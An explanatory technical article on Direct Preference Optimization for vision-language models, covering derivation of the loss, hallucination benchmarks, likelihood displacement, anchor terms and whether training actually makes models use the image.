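# Direct Preference Optimization for multimodal models and the use of the image

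## What is preference training for models that read images?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers give the model two responses to the same input, one marked as better, and adjust the model's weights so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The technique was developed on text-only models. From 2023 researchers also applied it to vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text, mostly because these models often described things that were not in the image. Much of that work uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs, without training a second model to score responses.

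Suppose a model is given a photo of a bowl of lemons and the question "What fruit is in the bowl?" A preference pair for this input consists of a chosen response, "lemons", and a rejected response, "apples". If the photo is replaced with one of a bowl of apples, "apples" becomes the right answer, even though the question and the two responses are the same. A model that uses the image at all must give different outputs for the two photos.

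### From picture to text

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *HII-DPO*, 2026). The encoder is a neural network, usually already trained on images, that turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers) describing its regions. The projector, a much smaller network, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents tokens, the words and word pieces it reads and writes. The decoder then receives the picture's and the question's vectors as one sequence and continues it as it would any text.

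The Portuguese model that Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) describe in *AMALIA-VL* is a typical case. It cuts a large image into tiles, adds a shrunken copy of the whole so that the overall layout survives, runs all of these through the same encoder, and passes the result through a two-layer projector. In the model family of Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, each image patch yields 1,024 vectors, which a further step compresses to 256. So even a one-patch photo of the lemons fills 256 places in the sequence, and the question fills fewer than ten. (This guarantees nothing about how much the picture influences the answer.)

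Some models have no image encoder inside the language model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) converts each image beforehand into codes from a fixed list of 131,072, and the model processes these codes the same way it processes words. The choice of design matters little for preference training, because in both designs the image is part of the input and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

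The model writes by repeating one step: it computes those probabilities, the software picks a token, and the token joins the sequence. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is therefore a sum, as Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out in *RLHF-V*. With $m$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the response:

$$\log \pi(y \mid m, q) = \sum_{i} \log \pi(y_i \mid m, q, y_{<i})$$

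Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the model splits "lemons" into "lem" and "ons", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.98. The response then has probability 0.49 and log-probability −0.71. One can get this number without having the model generate "lemons", by supplying the word and reading off the token probabilities. Each additional token adds a number that is at most zero to the sum, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities. Tokens also differ greatly in how much their probabilities depend on the image. After "lem", for example, "ons" is nearly certain whatever the bowl contains.

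### From demonstrations to preferences

A vision-language model first learns from very large collections of images and text, and then from a smaller set of good conversations, a step called supervised tuning. The loss in this second step is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated response. Wang, Gao and colleagues compute it only over the response's tokens, so that the model does not also learn to write the question.

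Yu and colleagues attribute much of what vision-language models make up to supervised tuning, which shows a model only correct descriptions and so gives it no training signal about which descriptions are wrong. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds that the people or programs writing the demonstrations do not know what the model can make out in the image. If the encoder blurs a street sign and the demonstration quotes the sign, tuning rewards the model for guessing. Both groups were arguing for their own methods, but Sun and colleagues also tried the alternative of filtering out bad tuning data, and their hallucination scores stayed about the same.

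Preference pairs supply the missing wrong answers. The older way of using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Sun and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply to images. They started from a model that had already had supervised tuning. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of its responses, at a total cost of about $3,000, and were told to choose the response with fewer unsupported claims. A second network, the reward model, learned to give the chosen response in each pair the higher score. The first model then wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the first model to raise its score, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

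This process is complicated because its last stage needs four networks (the model in training, its original version, the reward model, and another that estimates future reward), and the model has to keep generating text throughout. The reward model can also give high scores to poor responses. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary RLHF raised the score on a general conversation benchmark from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the score on their hallucination test at 1.8. They attributed this to longer responses that earned high rewards. The hallucination score rose to 2.1 only after they gave the reward model extra facts, such as captions of each image.

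DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, removes the reward model and the sampling. It uses the policy, which is the model being trained, and a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before preference training. The reference is typically the supervised-tuned model (*VaPR*, 2025). Instead of a reward, DPO uses how much the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference, and the loss compares this quantity for the two responses in a pair. Training then looks much like supervised tuning on a fixed dataset.

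Wang, Gao and colleagues treat DPO as an offline form of reinforcement learning. They report that offline methods train more efficiently but usually have a lower performance ceiling than online methods, in which the model keeps generating new responses. They first run an offline stage, using responses that several models can share, and then an online stage.

### Where the pairs come from

The most direct source of preference pairs is human correction. Yu and colleagues collected 1,400 responses from a vision-language model and asked annotators to rewrite the false segments and leave everything else alone. The original became the rejected response and the corrected text the chosen one. Responses averaged 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections each, most often to objects (41%), positions (20%) or numbers (17%). Because the two texts match outside the corrections, they differ mainly in how accurately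 they describe the image. Two unrelated answers also differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and a model can learn to prefer any of those instead of accuracy.

A stronger model is a cheaper source of preference data. *Silkie* (2023) introduced a set of some 80,000 instructions with responses from 12 vision-language models, rated by GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading model. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account and reports 82,400 instructions and 399,400 preference pairs. GPT-4V rated each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical soundness, at a cost of about 0.4 cents per instruction. The response with the higher average rating in each pair was chosen, so a helpful-sounding response could be preferred even if it was less accurate about the image.

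To check the ratings, Li and colleagues had people judge 200 of the comparisons. GPT-4V agreed with them 76% of the time, as often as the people agreed with each other. That is decent for a subjective task, but some of GPT-4V's errors came from misreading the image. The ratings do carry information. When the team instead labelled the longest response as chosen, the model's perception score on a general benchmark fell from 1,439 to 1,334, whereas the GPT-4V labels raised it to 1,540. The dataset is now commonly used for training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, used it in the experiment in which they found that the images might hardly matter to DPO.

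Developers of recent open models use DPO in different ways. Glória-Silva and colleagues generated 32 candidate answers per prompt with their own model, used a second model to polish them and a third to score them, and added 100,000 examples from the InternVL3.5 preference data. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online variant, in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt and a "text-based reward model" ranks them. If that reward model receives only text, it cannot check the responses against the image. Xu and colleagues use no images in their DPO stage.

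### Hallucination and the language prior

In this literature, a hallucination is a statement in the response that the image does not support, even if the statement is plausible. For example, Sun and colleagues showed two models a parked motorcycle and asked for the gender of the person riding it. One model answered that the rider was a woman, and the other said a man. When Yu and colleagues had people check responses in 2023, they found hallucinations in 45.9% of those from GPT-4V, the best model they tested, and in about 61% of those from the better open models. Those models are long out of date, and the figures are now useful mainly for explaining why so many researchers took up the problem at once.

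One source of such errors is the language prior, which is how likely the model would find each possible response from the text alone, without the image. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model mentions a kitchen and then a sink because the two words often occurred together in its training text. If bowls of apples are more common in that text than bowls of lemons, the prior makes "apples" the more likely answer for both photos. Yang and colleagues attribute the strength of the prior to a dominant language model paired with a weaker vision encoder. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the training data.

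The prior is also right most of the time. Most kitchens, for example, do have sinks. A model can therefore answer correctly about an ordinary photo while barely using the image, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that the model used it.

### How researchers measure hallucination

Sun and colleagues built MMHalBench from 96 open-ended questions about images, which they chose because an early model hallucinated when answering them. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, as *Attention Reallocation* (2025) describes, and researchers report the average grade and the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

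The original grader compares the answer with a list of object names and an answer written by a person, without access to the image. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with human judges in 94% of cases, but Yu and colleagues judged it unreliable at spotting hallucinations and used people instead. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports disagreement with about 20% of the scores that were checked by hand. OpenAI has also retired the original version of GPT-4, as *SHIELD* (2025) notes, so scores from different years may come from different graders. With 96 questions, a gap of two percentage points in the hallucination rate amounts to about two answers.

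Object HalBench tests a model's detailed descriptions of photos by comparing the objects in each description with the labels that annotators gave the photo. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use 300 such cases. The benchmark's two scores follow the CHAIR metric from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object (the original paper counted sentences), and CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is the share of all object mentions that are hallucinated. The metric covers 80 kinds of object, including apples but not lemons, and does not detect wrong colours or positions.

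A model can improve both CHAIR scores by saying less. *AMBER* (2023) therefore measures coverage alongside its hallucination rates. Coverage is the fraction of the annotated objects that the description mentions. If annotators listed a bowl, lemons, a table and a window, and the description mentions only the bowl and the lemons, coverage is 50%. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the generative part of AMBER uses 1,004 annotated images, and that AMBER averages its scores image by image while Object HalBench pools all mentions. CHAIR figures from the two tests are therefore not comparable.

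HallusionBench is the closest to the example of the two bowls of fruit. It pairs the same yes-or-no question with an original image and an edited copy, and the edit can change the right answer. One of its scores gives credit only when the model answers every version of the question correctly.

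## How does the DPO loss work when the response depends on an image?

DPO computes a loss for each preference pair and trains the model to lower it. The loss depends on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. All four log-probabilities depend on the image, which is part of the input. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss for text prompts from the objective that RLHF maximises. Nothing in the derivation requires the prompt to be text, so for a vision-language model one can replace the prompt with an image $m$ and a question $q$.

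### From a reward to a loss

Suppose some function $r(m,q,y)$ scores the response $y$ to question $q$ about image $m$. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)}\big[r(m,q,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid m,q)\big)$$

averaged over the images and questions in the training data. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over the same responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the policy and the reference give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta>0$ is the price of moving away from the reference.

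The best policy has an exact formula. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, because it does not generally sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, the partition function $Z(m,q)$, turns it into one:

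$$\pi^*(y\mid m,q)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}}{Z(m,q)},\qquad Z(m,q)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $\beta\log Z(m,q)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The term $Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

For the photo of lemons, suppose the only possible responses are "lemons" and "apples", with reference probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, $Z$ is $0.4e+0.6\approx1.69$ and the best policy outputs "lemons" with probability 0.64. With $\beta=0.1$, that probability is 0.9999.

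A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z$ this way. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}+\beta\log Z(m,q)$$

(Wang, Zhou and colleagues print the last term as plain $Z$, without $\beta$ or the logarithm. Their loss is still right, because the term drops out in the next step.)

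Preference data record which of two responses a person chose, but give no reward for either. The Bradley-Terry model (1952) relates choices to rewards by assuming that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. When we substitute the formula for the reward into $r_w-r_l$, the two $\beta\log Z(m,q)$ terms cancel because both responses answer the same question about the same image. If the images were different, $Z$ would be a different sum for each response, and the terms would not cancel.

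What remains is a formula for the probability of each recorded choice, in terms of a policy and the reference. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the probability of the choices in the data. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m,q)}\right)$$

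Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, written $\hat r_w$ for the chosen response and $\hat r_l$ for the rejected one. Their difference is the margin $M$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(M)$.

The derivation assumes that the policy can reach $\pi^*$, which means that training can set the probability of each response independently. A network with shared weights can't do that in general. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. DPO started from equal probabilities, with an average reward of 1, and ended at probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best response became the least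 likely, and the average reward fell to 0.895. When each pair of responses was compared equally often, DPO instead raised the average reward to 1.17. Real networks are much more flexible than this policy, so the example shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

### What one training step does

The reference is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities respond to a change in the weights. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

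$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes the probability of the rejected response down with the same weight.

That weight, $\sigma(-M)$, is the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong preference. It is 0.5 before training, when the policy equals the reference and every margin is zero. For a pair that the policy has come to order wrongly, with a margin of −1, it is 0.73, and for a pair with a margin of 3 it is 0.05. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. (Their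 appendix prints the weight with the sign of the margin reversed, which would concentrate training on the pairs already in the right order. The main text has it right.)

The parameter $\beta$ determines how far the log-probabilities must move to produce a given margin. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. At $\beta=0.5$, the factor is only $e^2$, about 7. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far before the pair's weight in the gradient becomes small. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation; Wang, Zhou and colleagues used 0.1 with images.

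$\beta$ plays a different role here than in the RLHF objective, where it weights a KL penalty averaged over everything the policy might write. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ scales only the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair, so the loss doesn't limit either log-ratio by itself.

### A lower loss with a less likely chosen response

In this example, $\beta=0.1$, and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −20 to the chosen description and −18 to the rejected one. The table compares two results of training.

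| | Chosen, log-probability | Rejected, log-probability | Implicit rewards | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −19 | −22 | 0.1 and −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −25 | −30 | −0.5 and −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

The middle row shows the desired result of preference training. The bottom row has a lower loss, even though the chosen response became $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely. The loss is lower because the rejected response's probability fell even more, by a factor of about 163,000.

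If the chosen description has 30 tokens, a fall of 5 in its log-probability makes each token about 15% less likely on average. This matters because the same weights produce the tokens of every other description of the photo, even though nobody expects the model to reproduce the chosen one word for word and its probability was only about two in a billion to begin with.

A falling loss doesn't guarantee that the model ranks the two responses correctly. If the log-probability of the chosen response stays at −20 and that of the rejected one falls from −18 to −19, the margin is 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.644, but the rejected response is still more likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a related point about a common measure of progress, which counts how often training shifts the odds toward the preferred response. A high count does not establish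 that the model's own responses have improved, since both responses in a pair may have lost probability.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this behaviour likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It means that the loss goes down but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends up lower than before training. It is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it or something close to it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as on the training pairs.

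The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so when the chosen and the rejected response both become less likely, at least one other response becomes more likely. This is harmless if "lemons" loses probability to "some lemons". Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and they call cases catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

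They produced catastrophic cases in a simple setting, where a text-only language model reads a statement and answers in one token whether it agrees. After brief supervised tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten different prompts. When they trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

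The model's last layer scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of that token's fixed-length vector and a hidden vector, which represents everything read so far. One effect of a DPO step is to move the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

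Here is a made-up example with two numbers per token. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0), where the first number measures denial and the second emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, that of "No" by −0.2, and that of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, and "Yes" has gained on both. (A real training step also changes the token vectors themselves, which gives "No" some extra help.)

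For longer responses, the hidden vectors along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^{w},\ \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^{l}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_k^{w}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^w$ and $h_{k'}^l$ are the hidden vectors from which the model computes successive tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. To test the score, they sorted a text preference dataset by it and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, while in groups with low scores they gained probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the outcome. This matters for images because the pairs that Yu and colleagues made by correcting a model's descriptions have nearly identical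 wording. Training on such pairs could lower the probability of the chosen responses, but checking this risk would require computing a score like CHES on the model itself.

Displacement can make a model worse at what it was trained to do. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. They note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

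A DPO step doesn't always lower the probability of the chosen response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but also made other responses with similar meanings more likely. The paper suggests that these effects between pairs may cause displacement over a full training run. They can't be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement when training on one prompt.

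### Displacement when the response describes an image

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that displacement is especially harmful in vision-language models. Two descriptions of the same photo usually name many of the same objects correctly. They argue that lowering the probability of the rejected description also lowers the probability of its correct words, and the lost probability goes to whatever the language prior favours. They call this "Visual Anchor Collapse".

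The gradient supports only part of this account. Suppose the chosen description is "the bowl on the table holds lemons and a spoon" and the rejected one has "apples" instead of "lemons". Through the word "holds", both contain the same tokens after the same context, so the upward and downward pushes on those tokens' probabilities cancel exactly. The words "and a spoon" follow different text in the two descriptions, so the pushes on them need not cancel, and the net effect could raise or lower the probability of "spoon".

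Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 in-house preference pairs, keeping the vision encoder and projector frozen. In their analysis of ordinary DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the reward of the rejected responses reached −25. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still far more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, so the decline does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement.

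Their remedy, ACPO, weakens the push on the rejected response once the pair is far enough apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\alpha\,\hat r_l\big),\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\hat r_w-\tau}{\hat r_l},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The target $\tau$ is 0.1 times the combined number of tokens in the two responses, and the optimiser treats $\alpha$ as a constant. For two responses of 50 tokens each, $\tau$ is 10. If the implicit rewards are 2 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, the formula gives an $\alpha$ of 2, which is clipped to 1, so the loss is ordinary DPO. If the rewards are 5 and −10, the margin of 15 exceeds the target, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the rejected response gets half the weight. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues kept $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.95.

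The implicit rewards ended near +10 and −20 with ACPO. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before preference training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with DPO lowering the score and ACPO raising it.

It is less clear whether ACPO did so by protecting the chosen responses. The method from *DPO-Shift*, one of Huang and colleagues' baselines, gained only about half as much chosen reward as ACPO and still scored 89.00 with the larger model. Another baseline, IPO, barely changed the rewards and scored 88.71. The comparison also relies on a private dataset. In Huang and colleagues' case study, the ACPO model directs more attention to the image than the DPO model does, but more attention to image tokens doesn't necessarily mean that the answer depends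 on them.

In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues also weaken the rejected term, but their concern is rejected responses to which the model already gives very low probability. Pushing such a response down further tends to concentrate probability on the most likely response. If the language prior has made "apples" the most likely answer to the photo of lemons, "apples" may gain probability even though it was not the chosen response in any pair. The weight $\sigma(-M)$ does shrink for easy pairs, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it shrinks too slowly. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a second weight, which approaches zero as the response's average log-probability per token falls.

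### The anchor term

A more direct remedy is to add a loss for the chosen response alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues add this anchor term in their method, mDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\delta\right)$$

With $\delta$ set to 0, the term is $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)$. This term grows as the chosen response becomes less likely relative to the reference model, and shrinks as the response becomes more likely.

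In the worked example, the anchor term is 0.644 when the chosen response rises by 1 and 0.974 when it falls by 5. Adding the DPO loss gives totals of 1.118 and 1.377, so the loss is now lower when the chosen response rises. However, the total before training is 1.386, so the outcome in which both responses fall is still a slight improvement. The anchor increases the loss for displacement but does not rule it out, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues overstate its effect when they describe it as forcing the chosen reward to be positive.

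Their full method scored 2.96 out of 6 on MMHalBench with Bunny, a three-billion-parameter model, and 2.50 without the anchor. On Object HalBench, 27.0% of responses contained a hallucinated object with the anchor and 34.3% without it. The full method also includes a loss that compares two images. When they removed that loss and kept the anchor, the MMHalBench score was 2.36, against 2.28 for plain DPO. The anchor alone therefore did little on this test, and most of its benefit appeared only in combination with the image comparison. One possible reason is that the image comparison is also a relative loss, which can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely under both images. Adding anchors that lowered the probability of the rejected response, or of the chosen response under the rejected image, brought no clear gain.

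*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of anchor in IC-VCO, a method that shows the model two images at once. Removing the anchor lowered the overall score across five benchmarks from 63.35 to 61.15, more than removing any other component did. The effect varied a lot between tests. In AMBER, accuracy on questions about objects' attributes fell from 82.2 to 77.8, while accuracy on relations between objects rose from 70.5 to 73.6. On HallusionBench, the average of the three scores fell by only 0.3 points.

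In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues added a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, which is similar to the anchor. This prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than adding this term did, and it required no change to the loss.

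## Why can the loss fall without the model using the image?

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the margin, and it falls as the margin rises. Training can raise the margin by making the model better at telling lemons from apples, or by making responses like the chosen one more likely whatever the photo shows. If the model learns only the second, it has an image-blind reward, which depends on the question and the response but not on the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "unconditional preference". They suspected it when a model trained without any images did about as well as one trained with them.

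### Splitting the margin

Suppose we take the photo away from both the policy and the reference model and compute the margin again, from the question and the two responses alone. Call this the text part. Whatever the photo $m$ adds to it or subtracts from it is the image part:

$$M(m)=M_{\text{text}}+M_{\text{image}}(m)$$

*PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) splits the policy's log-probabilities this way, leaving out the reference model and $\beta$. The split works equally well with both included.

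The loss is $-\log\sigma(M_{\text{text}}+M_{\text{image}})$, so it depends only on the sum of the two parts. On the training pair, a model with a text part of 2.5 and an image part of 0.5 has a loss of 0.049, and so does a model with a text part of 0 and an image part of 3. Suppose that replacing the lemons in the photo with apples reverses the sign of the image part. The margin in favour of "lemons" is then 2 for the first model and −3 for the second, so only the second has learned to prefer "apples" when the photo shows apples.

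The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so an image part of zero means that training hasn't changed the photo's influence on the choice between the two responses. The model may still use the photo, but training can still make its answers worse. Suppose the reference model answers both photos correctly, with log-odds of "lemons" over "apples" of +3 for the lemons and −3 for the apples (about 95% confidence each time). DPO then raises the text part to 0.5 and leaves the image part at zero. At $\beta=0.1$ this adds 5 to the log-odds for both photos, which become +8 and +2. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, and swapping the photos still changes the log-odds by 6, but the model now answers "lemons" to both.

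Feng and colleagues say a model has "across-image insensitivity" when removing the key content from the image barely changes the margin. It has "within-image insensitivity" when the image barely helps to separate the chosen response from the rejected one. They infer that in the second case the whole margin must be near zero, but this is wrong because the margin also has a text part, which can be arbitrarily large even if the image part is zero. So a loss that enlarges the margin between two responses does not necessarily reduce the insensitivity.

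Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, argue that DPO optimises the margin for one fixed input and never rewards a larger margin when the model gets richer context. This is right in that the loss never compares two inputs. An increase in the margin lowers the loss by the same amount whether it comes from the image or the text. They also found that extra context increased the margin by close to zero after DPO and two variants of it. However, the context they removed was an auxiliary caption, and they kept the image. A model that reads the photo well has little to gain from a caption, so this measurement is weak evidence about the use of images.

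### The lowest loss without the image

The bound below limits how far the loss can fall if the model learns nothing from the image. It comes from textbook facts about entropy rather than from the DPO literature.

Put the two responses of each pair in random order, and let the label $L$ record which of them the annotator chose. Let $t$ stand for all the text, meaning the question and both responses. The model's margin amounts to a prediction of $L$, and the DPO loss is the usual log loss of that prediction. If the prediction $p_\theta$ uses only the text, its average loss is

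$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=H(L\mid t)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(L\mid t)\,\|\,p_\theta(L\mid t)\big)\big]\;\ge\;H(L\mid t)$$

The conditional entropy $H(L\mid t)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the text. No image-blind model can have a lower expected loss. For a model that also uses the image, the lower limit is $H(L\mid t,m)$. The difference between the two limits is the most that the image can save:

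$$I(L;m\mid t)=H(L\mid t)-H(L\mid t,m)\;\le\;H(L\mid t)$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the label and the image given the text, or how much the image helps predict the label once the text is known. The better the text predicts the label, the less the image can add.

Suppose some cue in the text points to the chosen response in 90% of pairs. It could be that the chosen response is longer, or hedges more, or names the more common object. If nothing else in the text helps, the image-blind floor is

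$$-0.9\log 0.9-0.1\log 0.1\approx 0.325\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 nats. Without the image, a model can lower this to 0.325, more than halfway to zero, by giving every pair a margin of 2.2 in the direction of the cue. Using the image can then lower the loss by at most another 0.325 nats, or less if the labels are noisy. When 5% of the labels are unpredictable even with the image, the lowest achievable loss is 0.199, so the image can reduce the loss by only 0.127.

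The floor applies to the average loss on new pairs. A large network can memorise which response won in each training pair, so its training loss can approach zero without an image or any general cue. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained on each of their 10,000 pairs three times.

### How much the text gives away

A 90% cue is plausible. In *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), Li, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, into reward models on each of three preference datasets, once with the images and once without them. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The datasets were VLFeedback, which contains GPT-4V ratings; RLHF-V, which contains human corrections; and POVID, which makes its rejected responses by inserting hallucinations into good answers.

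| Dataset | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Most that images could save (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 85.4% | 87.1% | 0.42 |
| RLHF-V | 85.5% | 87.0% | 0.41 |
| POVID | 99.5% | 100.0% | 0.03 |

The last column is the entropy of a label that one can predict with the accuracy in the first column. Apart from sampling error, it is an upper limit on how much the image can explain, because the text may hold cues that this model missed. For POVID, the limit is close to zero. The other two leave a fair amount for the image to explain, but adding the images raised accuracy by less than two points.

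Some of this text-only accuracy is legitimate. GPT-4V rated the VLFeedback responses partly for helpfulness, and a reader can often tell that a response is unhelpful without seeing the image. A model can learn to be more helpful from such a pair without learning to use the image.

More worryingly, reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset but only 68.1% on the other two. Li, Wen and colleagues then split the pairs from the other datasets by whether the text-only model had judged them correctly. The models trained with images were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong than on those it got right. Some gap is expected, since a few pairs are probably hard for any model, but this one is large.

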